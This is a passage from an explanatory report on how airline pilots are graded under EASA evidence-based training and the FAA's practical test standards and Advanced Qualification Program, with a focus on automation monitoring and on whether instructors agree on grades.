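- The same crew notices too late and flies through its cleared altitude, then recovers well after a controller's call or a collision warning. The grade can be 3 if everything else went very well, and otherwise 2.
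- A crew abandons a badly set-up approach, but well below the height at which it should have done so. The grade is probably 2 and at most 3.
- A crew knowingly continues such an approach to landing, with no emergency to justify it. If training can't correct the weakness within the module, the grade is 1.

EASA doesn't consider a flight that needed a collision warning unsafe if the crew responded in time, because it wants instructors to grade what happened, not what would have happened. Two instructors can agree more easily on events than on hypothetical ones. However, a careless pilot can get a good outcome by luck. This matters less in a simulator, where the instructor decides whether another aircraft is nearby, but it would matter a great deal when grading a grid operator during real work.

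### What a low grade sets in motion

The VENN rules refer to three levels of recorded detail. Level 0 records only whether the pilot was competent. Level 1 gives each competency a grade from 1 to 5. Level 2 adds the behaviours the pilot showed or failed to show. Instructors record the evaluation and scenario-based phases at level 1. They record the manoeuvres phase at level 0 if the pilot was competent and at level 2 if not.

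Pilots learn most from seeing which behaviours were missing from an assessment, airlines use the grades to spot trends, and the national authority mainly needs to know who is competent. EASA advises against combining the nine grades into one mark from 1 to 5. A pilot with a 5 in automation, a 2 in manual control and mostly 3s elsewhere has no obvious overall grade, and an average would hide the 2.

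Low grades have consequences:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| A 1 in any competency | Level 2 record and extra simulator training. No unsupervised airline flying until every competency reaches at least 2. |
| A 2 in any competency | Level 2 record |
| A 2 in one module, then a 2 in the same competency in the next evaluation | Tailored training in that module's scenario-based phase |
| A 2 in the same competency in three modules running | Tailored training. If the grade is still 2 afterwards, extra simulator training within three months, but the pilot may keep flying. |
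| A 2 in four or more competencies in an evaluation | Tailored training. If four or more are still at 2 when the module ends, extra simulator training within three months, but the pilot may keep flying. |
| A 2 in five or more competencies in one simulator session | The pilot should not return to unsupervised airline flying |

Tailored training normally changes the programme for simulator time the pilot would have had anyway, while extra simulator training adds a session. With modules six months apart, a pilot who keeps getting a 2 for automation would start tailored training after about six months and have an extra session by about month fifteen. A pilot who alternates between 2 and 3 from module to module might never trigger either.

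A grade of 4 or 5 triggers no further action, so EASA suggests that airlines wanting a four-point scale merge those two grades and keep 1, 2 and 3 unchanged.

### Grading a missed mode change

In an invented case from an evaluation phase, a controller asks the crew to start descending early. The autopilot descends at 1,000 feet a minute and should steepen to about 2,000 once the aeroplane meets its planned path. Before then, the controller tells the crew to turn slightly, and the captain dials in the new heading. On some aircraft, leaving the stored route cancels this kind of descent, and the autopilot switches by itself to vertical-speed mode and holds 1,000 feet a minute.

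The annunciator shows the change, but neither pilot mentions it. The first officer is on the phone to the cabin crew. Two minutes after the descent should have steepened, the first officer looks up and says they are 2,000 feet too high. The captain selects a steeper descent and uses the speed brakes, and the aeroplane is back on its path well before the approach. The crew has broken no clearance or speed limit.

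Each pilot gets a separate grade. The outcome rules out a 1 for the first officer's automation grade, since the crew lost some margin and recovered it with plenty of room. One assessor might call this "safe", which fits a 3 or a 4. Another might prefer "not unsafe", which fits a 2, because the crew took two minutes to notice something on the display in front of them.

To grade how many behaviours the pilot showed, the instructor looks at the whole phase. Suppose the phase called for all six behaviours, and the first officer showed four of them soundly but was inconsistent in detecting deviations and monitoring modes. The instructor could grade four of six as "many", and a generous one who counts the late catch as detecting a deviation could say "most".

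How often a pilot shows the required behaviours is harder to judge, because the rules specify behaviours shown "when required" but leave open which occasions count. Suppose a flight has ten automatic mode changes and the first officer immediately notices eight: all seven routine changes that happen on every flight, but only one of the three unexpected ones. An assessor who counts all ten might call that regular, while one who counts only the unexpected changes would say "occasionally". The stricter count is probably fairer, since a pilot can call out routine changes by rote.

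The "how well" judgment follows from the other two. The generous assessor decides that the first officer performed "adequately" and gives a 3, while the strict one decides on "the minimum acceptable level" and gives a 2. Both have applied the model properly. If the first officer also got a 2 for automation in the previous module, the strict grade leads to tailored training and the generous one doesn't. The captain, who never noticed the deviation but corrected it promptly, would more likely get a 2, unless the rest of the phase went well.

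Instructors could also disagree about which competency to mark. EASA's example of the wrongly selected altitude gives procedures and situation awareness as the root causes and doesn't mention the automation competency. An assessor following that example could put the missed call under procedures, praise the late catch under situation awareness, and leave automation at 3. The phone call, however, points to workload management. To choose between these, the instructor needs to know what the first officer was thinking. "I saw vertical speed and thought nothing of it" suggests a problem with understanding the automation, while "I was on the phone and never looked" suggests a workload problem.

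### Training without jeopardy, and the licence

The first officer has to be willing to admit not having looked. If pilots could lose their job by admitting it, they have a good reason to keep quiet, and the instructor would then train the wrong thing. This is probably the best argument for keeping most of the programme free of jeopardy, so that a mistake made while learning doesn't threaten the pilot's career. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/002/R* (2021) states the aim as maximising learning and minimising formal checking.

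EASA distinguishes formative assessment, which gives pilots feedback throughout the module, from summative assessment, which decides whether they meet the standard. In a full EBT programme, summative assessment takes place at the end of the evaluation phase and at the end of the module. In the scenario-based phase, the instructor can record "competent" or "not competent" instead of a grade from 1 to 5 if the numerical grades would damage trust.

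Airline pilots still need a valid licence, which they traditionally keep by passing a licence proficiency check. Airlines also run their own check twice a year. There are two kinds of EBT programme, and the "mixed" kind keeps both checks. According to EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO of Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2021), the evaluation phase and a tested version of the manoeuvres phase together meet the requirements of both checks, which leaves the scenario-based phase for training.

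In a "baseline" programme, EBT replaces both checks. To renew the licence, a pilot completes at least two modules while it is valid, along with ground training and a line evaluation, and an authorised person then fills in a form. There is no separate test. Authorities should approve a baseline programme only after at least three years of mixed EBT. Airlines still compare their grades with the old licence test criteria. The CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(2) Evidence-based training* explains that this comparison is a way to find out whether instructors as a group grade too high or too low, not a measure of individual pilots.

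The protection is only partial. EASA describes grades in the scenario-based phase as always formative, but a 2 from that phase counts towards tailored training, and five 2s there can stop a pilot from flying. This gives pilots who know the rules some reason to be cautious even while training. However, EASA lets the instructor correct an unsafe performance through training in the same module before recording a 1.

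### What EASA plans to change

The grading rules have probably not changed since 2021. EASA's consolidated rules of May 2026 still date the related provisions on training topics to the March 2021 decision. However, EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0599* (2025) sets out a full review of the rules on flight crew training, which will consider the alternative grading systems and shorter programmes that airlines have proposed. New European simulator rules will apply from April 2028, according to AFM's *EASA’s 2028 FSTD Rules Create New Course-Design Options for ATOs* (2026), but they concern the choice of training device, not grading.

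EASA also wants to extend competency-based training to courses for new captains and for pilots learning a new type of aircraft. EBT can begin with an evaluation because its pilots are already qualified on the aircraft. Pilots new to a type have to train before anyone can usefully assess them, and their course ends in a test they can fail, so keeping their training free of jeopardy will be harder.

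## Whether instructors agree on the grades, and whether the training works

One instructor could give the first officer who missed the mode change a 2, and another could give a 3. The degree to which different instructors give the same grade to the same performance is called concordance. Specialists separate agreement, which means that instructors' grades match one another, from alignment, which means that they match the reference grade of an expert panel. If the panel gives a pilot a 2 for automation and thirty instructors all give a 3, the instructors agree perfectly but are not aligned with the panel.

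### What European rules ask of airlines

An airline with an EBT programme must also run an "instructor concordance assurance programme". *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance* (Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues, 2024), a report written for EASA that doesn't represent the agency's own view, summarises the requirements. The airline has to check concordance at least once in every two-module cycle, which normally lasts a year, and needs a procedure for instructors who fall short. Complex airlines should analyse both agreement and alignment. Instructors take concordance training every year. An airline needs two years' experience of running the programme before its authority approves baseline EBT.

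The rules set no minimum score for agreement between instructors. The airline chooses its own statistics and thresholds, which the national authority has to accept. EASA prefers to look for improvement over time, and advises airlines to measure agreement on each competency separately, because instructors may grade manual flying consistently but not communication. It also warns of four kinds of instructor: the strict "butcher", the lenient "Santa Claus", the lazy one who gives nearly everybody a 3, and the "crazy" one who grades at the extremes. An instructor's average grade would reveal the first two kinds but could easily miss the others.

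For the yearly check, EASA suggests that instructors grade the same recorded or scripted performance. Over three years the recordings should cover every competency at two or more grade levels, and no instructor should see the same recording twice. In EASA's sample plan, instructors grade an automation performance that should get a 5 in the first year, a 2 in the second and a 1 in the third.

### When 82% agreement means nothing

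The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of performances to which two instructors give the same grade. It misleads when most grades are the same. Suppose two instructors, A and B, grade the same 100 sessions:

| | B gives 3 | B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| A gives 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two instructors agree in 82 sessions out of 100, but each gives a 3 in 90% of sessions and a 2 in the rest. If they had assigned grades at random at those rates, without watching the pilots, both would have given a 3 in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sessions and a 2 in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce the same 82% agreement.

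Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics EASA lists, measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.82-0.82}{1-0.82}=0$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, where kappa is 0, B gives a 2 to one of the ten pilots who get a 2 from A. B gives 2s at the same rate overall, so whether a pilot gets a 2 depends on who is grading.

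The same 82% agreement would be quite respectable if 2s and 3s were equally common. If both instructors gave a 3 in 41 of 100 sessions and a 2 in another 41, and each gave the higher grade in half of the other 18, chance alone would produce 50% agreement and kappa would be 0.64.

When low grades are rare, kappa depends heavily on a few sessions. Suppose two instructors grade the same 100 sessions. Both give a 3 in 94 sessions and a 2 in two. In the other four, one gives a 3 and the other a 2, with each instructor giving the lower grade twice. Raw agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.48. If they had agreed on a 2 in just one of those four, kappa would be 0.65. An airline can get a more stable kappa by testing its instructors on recordings in which poor performances are common.

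### Two methods for checking instructors

Ramsdale and colleagues recommend two methods, one using ordinary grades and the other using recordings. For the first, the airline calculates the percentage of pilots who received each grade from each instructor in the evaluation phase. Nine competencies and five grades make 45 distributions, but since most grades are 3s and 4s, the analysts can start with the 18 for those two. They leave out any instructor who has graded fewer than 30 crews (or 20, if 30 would exclude too many instructors).

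They then look for outliers with a standard rule based on the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. Suppose the middle half of instructors give a 4 for automation to between 15% and 25% of pilots. The range is ten points, and the rule flags anyone more than one and a half times that, or 15 points, below 15% or above 25%. The limits are therefore 0% and 40%, so the rule flags an instructor who gives a 4 to 45% of pilots but not one who never gives a 4.

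A flag is only a reason to look further. On a bell curve, the rule flags about 0.7% of people by chance (Ramsdale and colleagues put it at 2.7%, which looks like a slip). Over 18 distributions, an airline with 100 ordinary instructors would see about a dozen flags. A flag may also have an innocent explanation, and EASA mentions instructors who always teach a harder programme for future captains or who see the pilots in need of remedial training.

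To find out whether low grades reflect a strict instructor or weaker pilots, the analysts look up what other instructors gave the same pilots in another module. In one example, an instructor gave a 4 for procedures to about 34% of pilots, while the median instructor gave it to about 73%. If colleagues gave those same pilots 4s at the usual rate, the instructor is probably too strict. Ramsdale and colleagues would not show the instructor the figures, because the instructor might overcorrect. They would have a senior colleague watch one of the instructor's real sessions, and would put the instructor in a training group with well-calibrated colleagues.

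This method compares instructors with one another, so it cannot show whether the whole group is lenient. Ramsdale and colleagues assume that a large group will tend towards the expert view, but instructors at one airline have the same training and habits, so they could easily have the same bias.

The second method can detect a bias that the instructors share. About ten to fifteen instructors watch a recorded session of roughly 40 minutes and grade both pilots anonymously. They discuss their differences before seeing the reference grades, which come from five to ten experienced instructors who had no part in making the recording.

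Ramsdale and colleagues report results from a series of these exercises but not the number of instructors. On procedures, where the reference grade was 2, 46.4% gave a 2 and 56.9% gave a 1 or a 2. The other 43% saw no need for training. On communication, where the reference grade was 1, only 50.4% gave a 1, though 97.3% gave a 1 or a 2. They find this reassuring because nearly everybody recognised the risk. It is less reassuring because a 1 stops a pilot from flying and a 2 does not, so about half the instructors would have sent the pilot back to work on the communication grade alone.

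They suggest a target of 95% for agreement and alignment on the most important judgement, whether the pilot is competent. This would be far too easy to meet on ordinary sessions. At one airline whose grades they show, no more than 0.1% of captains got a 1 in any competency, so an instructor who passed everybody would be right more than 99% of the time. The target is useful only if the recordings include pilots who ought to fail.

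### What studies of assessors have found

An American study by Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, has the same problem with raw agreement. They showed 28 instructors at Delta a 25-minute video of a crew dealing with an engine failure, an abandoned landing and a second approach on limited fuel. The instructors marked 29 items as performed or not performed, and on average they matched the experts on 79.6% of them. But the crew had performed 23 of the 29 items, so an instructor who marked every item as performed would have matched the experts on 79.3%.

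The instructors spotted 68% of the items the crew had left out, whereas someone who ticked every box would have spotted none. But they credited the crew with the rest, and failed to credit 17% of what it had done. The average correlation between two instructors' marks was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. Experience made no difference. The grading form was new to the instructors and nobody had talked through the items beforehand, so the study probably understates how well instructors can grade. On the other hand, they only had to watch a video, whereas an instructor in a simulator also has to run the session.

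A much larger set of ratings comes from the training company conavitra. Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025) reports that conavitra's managing director, Frank Steiner, presented 2,662 of them at a conference while making the case for concordance training. Where the reference grades included a 1 or a 2, 67.7% of instructors also gave at least one 1 or 2, which Steiner counted as a success even if it was for the wrong competency. Where the reference grades were all 3 or higher, 28.2% of instructors still gave a 1 or a 2. Halldale doesn't break the results down by airline or recording.

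These rates probably don't carry over to real sessions. At the airline whose grades Ramsdale and colleagues show, at most about 4% of captains can have received any grade below 3, far fewer than the 28% in Steiner's study who wrongly received one. The pilots in the recordings may have been unusually borderline cases. Instructors may also grade a stranger on a screen more harshly than a colleague they will debrief afterwards.

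Most other research has looked at non-technical skills, such as teamwork and decision-making. In a European trial, O'Connor, Hoermann and colleagues gave 105 instructors from 14 airlines a short training session and had them rate captains and first officers in eight simulator videos. *The NOTECHS+*, a later summary of the results, reports that the instructors agreed closely with experts on broad categories of skill. Agreement on whether a pilot should pass was either very high or very low, as one would expect if some pilots were clear cases and others were borderline. The instructors also tended to grade skills that the experts had marked "not observed".

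Gontar and Hoermann (2015), in *Reliability of Instructor Pilots' Non-Technical Skills Ratings*, reported a pretest with two instructors. The average reliability between their first and repeat ratings was 0.6, so even one person's grades are not very stable. The instructors rated social skills more consistently than cognitive ones, and rated both more consistently when the crew was busy. The main study, *Interrater Reliability at the Top End*, instead found that cognitive skills were rated more consistently. Agreement was best for outstanding pilots, and was lower on pass or fail than on the finer scales. The paper recommends against basing a pass or fail decision on non-technical ratings alone.

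George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* shows that instructors at a regional airline graded technical performance and crew cooperation about equally consistently. The agreement index was 0.85 for technical performance and 0.86 for crew cooperation, on the same five parts of a simulated flight. However, a high score on this index is easy to reach. In its usual form, the index compares the spread of the grades with the spread if instructors picked every grade equally often, which hardly any instructor does. If 90% of a group gave a 3 and the rest a 2, the index on a five-point scale would be about 0.95. The two scores therefore don't show that either kind of grade is good.

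Two studies asked assessors for their reasons. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots graded performances on six criteria, and the grades varied considerably among examiners, captains and first officers. Eighteen pilots then graded in pairs while thinking aloud, and many of the differences turned out to have good reasons. In *Um estudo empírico sobre a avaliação do desempenho de pilotos*, Weber, Roth and colleagues had three pairs of captains assess two videos. Some pairs gave the same reasons for different grades, and some gave different reasons for the same grade. Two instructors who both give a 2 for automation may therefore want to train different things, which statistics based on grades would not reveal.

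### Whether automation is easier to grade

Ramsdale and colleagues found that instructors' grading habits varied less for automation, manual control and knowledge than for communication. They take this as a sign of better agreement among instructors, because technical competencies leave clearer evidence. An instructor can use heading, speed and altitude to judge whether a pilot held the intended path.

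Part of the difference may come from how rarely instructors use the other grades. These are some of the captains' grades at the airline mentioned above, with the agreement that two instructors would reach by drawing grades at random in the same proportions:

| Competency | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 79.5% | 20.5% | 67% |
| Manual control | 80.6% | 19.0% | 69% |
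| Communication | 55.3% | 44.3% | 50% |
| Leadership and teamwork | 33.0% | 66.9% | 56% |

Automation is already 17 points ahead of communication before anyone has watched a pilot. To the nearest tenth of a per cent, no captain got a 1 or a 2 for automation. Either all of them managed it adequately or the grades missed those who didn't.

The Delta study suggests the opposite. Instructors judged its four automation items correctly 64% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the other 25 items. Their accuracy on the four was 36%, 57%, 68% and 96%. The lowest score was for whether the crew had used automation to reduce its workload during the abandoned landing, which 64% of the instructors wrongly thought it had.

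Four items is a small sample, and two of them were among the crew's six omissions, which instructors judged less accurately than the rest. Even so, the two findings are compatible. Instructors can easily see whether an aeroplane stayed on its path, but they need to interpret whether the pilot chose a sensible level of automation or was really monitoring the modes, and those behaviours are the most specific to the automation competency. A grid operator's equivalent would consist almost entirely of behaviours that need interpretation, so grid trainers should not count on the narrower spread that Ramsdale and colleagues found.

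### Grades with nothing behind them

In *Why Competency-Based Training Can't Scale Without Intelligence*, a trade article tied to a 2026 training conference, O'Shea and Paillard report that about 95% of the "meets standard" grades in one airline's EBT cycle had no supporting comment and no record of the behaviours behind them. They call these "silent grades".

They run Amris Aviation, which sells software meant to fix this problem and is sponsoring the conference. They don't name the airline, say how many grades they counted or explain how they counted them, and one airline may not be typical. The figure is still plausible. The VENN rules require instructors to record behaviours for a 1 or a 2 but not for a 3, and Ramsdale and colleagues suggest selecting none for a 3. Many grades with no behaviours recorded could therefore comply with the rules.

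Grades of 3 with no supporting record are still a problem for anyone who wants to use the data, because a 3 from an instructor who saw all the required behaviours looks the same as one from an instructor who was too busy to notice them. O'Shea and Paillard give several reasons why instructors leave the record blank. Sessions end late at night, some forms let the instructor set every competency to 3 with one button, and the events that produce the most evidence, such as an engine failure, also keep the instructor busiest. Instructors may also leave the record blank if they don't trust the airline to use detailed records only for training.

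Requiring a minimum number of comments would leave fewer grades without comments, but could just as easily produce stock phrases. Ramsdale and colleagues warn of a similar problem with software for recording behaviours during the session. It can distract instructors, and by pressing them to pick behaviours as they watch, it can force concordance where there is none.

### Whether the training improves performance or safety

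Even perfectly consistent grades would not show that EBT makes pilots better. The most convincing evidence would be a controlled comparison. An airline would randomly assign similar crews to EBT or traditional checks, then test them all on an unfamiliar scenario, with assessors who didn't know which training each crew had received. Any large difference would probably be due to the training. Such a comparison would be hard to run, since an airline normally changes its programme for a whole fleet at once.

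Accidents are too rare to show whether the training works. IATA's count of 35 fatal accidents in five years averages seven a year, or roughly one for every five million flights. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one in a decade. If EBT halved the risk, the airline could not detect the improvement from its own record within any pilot's career. Researchers would need to measure something that happens more often, such as flying through a cleared altitude.

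An airline can more easily compare its own results before and after adopting EBT. It cannot use grades for this, because the grading scale is introduced with the programme. Flight data would be better, but other things also change over the same years, including aircraft, recruitment and traffic. A fall in altitude errors after the switch would be encouraging, especially if errors did not also fall in a fleet that had not yet switched.

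Training companies' claims are much less well supported. In Halldale's *CBTA/EBT implementation in Europe*, Peter Hogston of Acron Aviation credits the multi-crew pilot licence with shorter line training and better results in traditional checks. He gives no figures or comparison group, and the licence is for beginners, whereas EBT is for qualified pilots. O'Shea and Paillard cite Lufthansa's report that a programme running across its training has saved more than 54,000 tonnes of fuel since 2022. Fuel savings are weak evidence of safety, and the programme does not compare EBT with anything else. The 40% reduction in grading variance that O'Shea and Paillard attribute to their own product comes from modelling.

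Regulators choose between possible rules using impact assessments, which are forecasts. The summary of EASA's *Update of ORO.FC* (2018), the proposal that led to baseline EBT, says that the rules would contribute to "significant improvement in safety" by strengthening crews' competencies, at reasonable cost. EASA wrote this two years before the rules took effect, so it could not have measured their results. The forecast depends on better competencies making flights safer, which is the link in question. Under the draft rule, an airline had only to show how its programme would achieve "an equivalent level of safety" to the old one. That is a sensible condition for permitting a change, but an airline can meet it without showing that EBT is any better.

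Monitoring of automation should be tested separately, because trainees could improve overall without getting better at it. The most relevant observation comes from O'Shea and Paillard, who write that automation and flight-path problems plainly visible in an airline's flight data barely appear in its instructors' comments. They give no numbers and have the same commercial interest here. If they are right, though, automation grades would be a poor measure of whether monitoring has improved.

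A simulator could measure more directly how quickly pilots notice a mode change. It can log when the mode changes, and a cockpit recording shows when a pilot mentions it. An airline could time pilots on an unexpected mode change before training, just afterwards and six months later, and compare them with pilots who had practised something else. EASA acknowledges that crews are more vigilant in a simulator than on an ordinary flight, so any improvement would still need to be confirmed in flight data.

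### The case against the behaviour lists

No one has shown that grades predict safe flying, as ICAO claims in its definition of a competency. The most serious criticism of competency grading is that the lists should not be treated as valid until someone does. An airline could test the claim by checking whether pilots with low automation grades later had more mode-related deviations. However, most of the pilots would have the same grade, and at the airline with no 1s or 2s for automation, the test could only compare adequate pilots with good ones. The records are also hard to link because, as O'Shea and Paillard point out, airlines file training data by competency and flight data by event, such as an unstable approach.

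Defenders of competency grading can answer that traditional checks have the same problem, since flying a steep turn within limits doesn't predict safe flying either, and that the George Mason figures show no advantage for technical grades. This is a fair argument against going back to the old checks, but it doesn't show that the lists are valid.

A second criticism is that the behaviours are too general for instructors to apply consistently. Guimarães and Rodrigues (2025), in *Subjectivity Challenges in Evaluating Observable Behaviors in CBTA*, argue that subjective judgement can make the results less standardised and reliable. ICAO's answer is for airlines to adapt the list and write an evidence guide. But more specific wording may not be enough. The items in the Delta study were written for the specific flight being graded, yet only 36% of the instructors judged correctly whether the crew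 had followed the procedures for abandoning a landing on one engine. Goldsmith and colleagues thought some of the wording was ambiguous, and planned to rewrite it and go through the items with instructors. For instructors, practising together on real examples probably matters at least as much as the wording.

EASA intends the behaviours to explain a performance, so it matters whether instructors find the same cause. The captains in Weber's study sometimes did not. Ramsdale and colleagues propose measuring whether instructors pick the same key behaviours, but they list this last of five metrics in a rough order of priority. It should probably be nearer the top for an airline that wants to know what to train.

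## The American versions: automation as a task to be passed

American pilots also have to show that they can manage automation, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has mostly built its tests and training rules around tasks, such as flying a steep turn or diverting to another airport. Automation is awkward to include in a list of tasks because it comes up in nearly all of them. The FAA has included it differently for private pilots and for airlines.

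### Five actions for a private pilot

Applicants for a US private pilot certificate take a practical test, in which an examiner questions and flies with them. From June 2012 examiners worked from the FAA's *Private Pilot Practical Test Standards for Airplane* (2011), which lists tasks from preparing for the flight to parking the aeroplane. For each task the FAA specified what the applicant should do, under what conditions and to what standard. In a steep turn, for example, the applicant had to stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude.

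The FAA put automation in a separate section on single-pilot resource management, which means making good use of every person, instrument and piece of information available to a pilot flying alone. According to Flying, a magazine for pilots, this section replaced a much shorter one on crew resource management, and the FAA added it to the commercial pilots' standards too. One of its six parts was automation management, which listed five things the applicant should do:

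1. Explain how to recognise the current mode of the autopilot or flight management system.
2. Explain how to recognise expected and unexpected changes of mode or status.
3. State, at any time during the flight, the current mode and the next one expected.
4. Use the automation to reduce workload, as appropriate for the phase of flight and in emergencies.
5. Notice unexpected mode changes in good time and promptly return the automation to the correct mode.

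The third action makes a good test item. Suppose an aircraft is climbing on autopilot at 700 feet a minute towards a selected altitude of 5,000 feet. At 4,000 feet the examiner asks for the current and next modes, and the applicant answers "vertical speed, then altitude capture". The examiner can check the first half of the answer against the display straight away and the second half a little over a minute later. An applicant can read the current mode off the display but has to understand the system to predict the next one. The question therefore lets the examiner observe part of the applicant's monitoring, which is hard to do with ICAO's behaviour 3.6.

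The weakness is that the applicant looks at the display because the examiner has asked. The fifth action is better evidence of monitoring, but only if a mode changes unexpectedly during the test. The FAA did require examiners to create realistic distractions in flight, which gave an inattentive pilot more chances to miss something.

The FAA called single-pilot resource management a set of "skill competencies" that "must be evident in all Tasks", which comes close to ICAO's idea of a competency. But the test was still pass or fail, and failing any task meant failing the test. An examiner who failed someone over one of the FAA's areas of special emphasis, such as resource management, had to name the task in which the problem arose. Applicants who passed got a certificate but no grade for automation. The five actions may also have been less binding than they look, because the same document defined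 "must" as marking a requirement and "should" as marking only something desirable.

The Airman Certification Standards have since replaced this document. The FAA's *Private Pilot* (2016) edition replaced the old standards for private pilots in June 2016, and its *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating for Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2019) did the same for airline pilots three years later. The new standards cover knowledge, risk management and flying proficiency. The FAA's *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen* (2024) added them, and the older test standards still in use, to the agency's regulations without major changes to the tests.

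### An airline programme built from task analysis

Airlines can train under the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), a voluntary alternative to the traditional rules. In Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT*, Douglas Farrow, who managed the programme for the FAA for ten years, and KD VanDrie, who managed it at US Airways, say that about 90% of US airline pilots train under it.

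The programme grew out of a government and industry task force on crew performance, which recommended in 1988 that the FAA approve training based on its content instead of a set number of hours. The FAA allowed this under a special rule in 1990 and made the rule permanent in 2005. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), an airline can propose changes to what, how, when and where it trains and tests its crews. It must document each departure from the traditional rules and collect enough data to show that safety is at least equivalent.

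The airline starts with a job task analysis, which divides the pilot's job into tasks and subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and attitudes that each requires. From these it writes proficiency objectives. FAA rules require a description of the knowledge, job skills and qualification standards for each objective. A hypothetical task is descending to cross a waypoint at 10,000 feet. The pilot needs to know which actions cancel the planned descent, must be able to read the mode display, and meets the standard by crossing within 200 feet of the target altitude. If several tasks depend on the same knowledge and skills, the airline can teach only one of those tasks.

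The airline develops the programme in five phases, from the application to continuing operations, and the FAA approves each in turn. Evaluators then rate tasks, manoeuvres and groups of events on a four- or five-point scale. Farrow and VanDrie put the total at more than 50 grades and ratings per pilot in each recurrent training cycle. The airline removes the names and sends the data to the FAA every month. If pilots do badly on an objective, the programme's designers look for the fault first in the curriculum, then in the standards, and if necessary in the original task analysis.

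An evaluator who gives a substandard rating must also record a reason code, a broad explanation such as workload management or communication. Suppose a pilot misses an unexpected mode change during a descent, another during a go-around and a third during a diversion. The pilot gets low ratings on three different tasks, and only the reason codes can show that they have the same cause. If the airline's list has no code for automation, one evaluator might choose "workload" and another "knowledge of procedures", and nobody would see the pattern.

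AQP also calibrates evaluators by training them to apply the rating scale in the same way. The FAA's *AQP Reference Library* includes a sample job task analysis and sample qualification standards for instructors and evaluators, so an airline can treat assessing as a job with its own tasks. Farrow and VanDrie say calibration is one of the ideas that EBT's designers took from AQP.

### How AQP differs from evidence-based training

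| | AQP | EBT |
|---|---|---|
| What the curriculum is organised around | Tasks, divided into hundreds of specific skills and pieces of knowledge | Eight or nine broad competencies |
| Who it covers | Pilots at every stage, flight attendants and dispatchers | Qualified pilots in recurrent training |
| When the crew flies the main evaluation scenario | At the end | At the start |
| What assessors rate | Tasks, manoeuvres and groups of events | Competencies |
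| Grades sent to the regulator | Monthly, without names | Varies by country and airline |

Instructors use an evaluation at the start to find out what each pilot needs to practise, and one at the end to check whether the practice worked. Farrow and VanDrie object that EBT appears to have a test before the training and none after it. This is less true of the European version, in which the instructor also decides at the end of the module whether the pilot is competent. AQP also has an early diagnosis, in which crews fly "first look" manoeuvres with no briefing or practice so the airline can see what they have retained since the last cycle.

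The programmes are more alike in practice than they appear in the table. EBT instructors use flight tasks to bring out the competencies, and AQP designers use broad crew skills when they write scenarios. Several AQP airlines have also replaced their reason codes with the eight ICAO competencies. Their data are still not equivalent to EBT grades, because evaluators have to record a reason only for substandard ratings, although the FAA encourages them to record one for every rating.

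### Whether AQP counts as competency-based

In a 2016 book on competency-based education in aviation, Kearns, Mavin and Hodge called AQP only "similar" to a competency-based programme. Farrow and VanDrie quote their explanation that AQP is built around tasks and procedures and may neglect non-technical skills such as communication.

Farrow and VanDrie reply that AQP comes from a different tradition of competency-based training. They trace it to the Second World War, when the US military had to train millions of people quickly and psychologists such as Robert Gagné advised it to teach exactly what each job required. They count the small units of knowledge and skill in a task analysis as competencies too, calling them "micro" competencies, as opposed to ICAO's "macro" ones. They add that AQP was the first aviation programme to build crew skills into all parts of pilot training, and that it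 pioneered the realistic evaluation flight.

They seem right about non-technical skills. The FAA requires airlines to include crew skills in the task analysis and to evaluate crews in realistic scenarios, so the criticism fits traditional training better than AQP. Their case is weaker on the word "competency". They concede that AQP matches ICAO's broad definition of competency-based training but not its definition of a competency. ICAO's competencies apply across tasks, whereas AQP's micro competencies are components of individual tasks. To learn how well its pilots manage automation in general, an airline would have to combine dozens of ratings.

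A general rating of a competency may not be useful. ICAO assumes that competencies transfer from one situation to another, but when an airline industry committee developed the AQP evaluation in the early 1990s, its members were surprised to see crews manage workload well in one scenario and badly in the next. If that observation is typical, a single grade for workload management averages largely unrelated performances, and ratings of individual tasks may be more useful to a trainer. Farrow and VanDrie think that technical competencies, which include automation, probably transfer better.

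Farrow and VanDrie also write that no airline in AQP has had a fatality attributed to pilot error in more than 15 years. Both spent much of their careers on AQP, and it's unclear how much of this record is due to the programme rather than to modern aircraft or the safety reporting programmes that the FAA ran from the same office. The record does support their more modest argument that American airlines would need strong evidence before switching to EBT, and no one has yet produced it. The FAA hasn't settled the matter either, and FlightGlobal has reported that the agency plans to study competency-based methods.

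### The flight path before the automation

The FAA's most detailed advice on automation is in *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123), an advisory circular issued in November 2022. It covers automation as one of four linked subjects, along with manual flying, monitoring, and managing the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed, height and thrust). US rules already require airlines to train pilots in these subjects, but the circular's advice on how to do it isn't binding.

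The emphasis on the flight path came from a working group of regulators, airlines and researchers that reported in 2013. SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2025) lists the group's 18 recommendations, including that airlines should focus their policies on managing the flight path rather than the automated systems. The FAA circular explains that a policy that deals only with using the automation can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the machine, when it should always stay with the pilots.

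Three of the circular's examples show how this works. In one, a pilot expects a level right turn after reprogramming the flight management system, but the aeroplane rolls left and pitches up, so the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. In another, the automatic descent isn't holding the intended path, and the pilot switches to vertical-speed mode. In the third, a warning of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) sounds, the automation switches to its escape manoeuvre, and the pilot lets it continue. Pilots can get all three right by asking where the aeroplane is going and where it should be going, whereas following a rule such as "disconnect when the automation surprises you" would be a mistake in the third.

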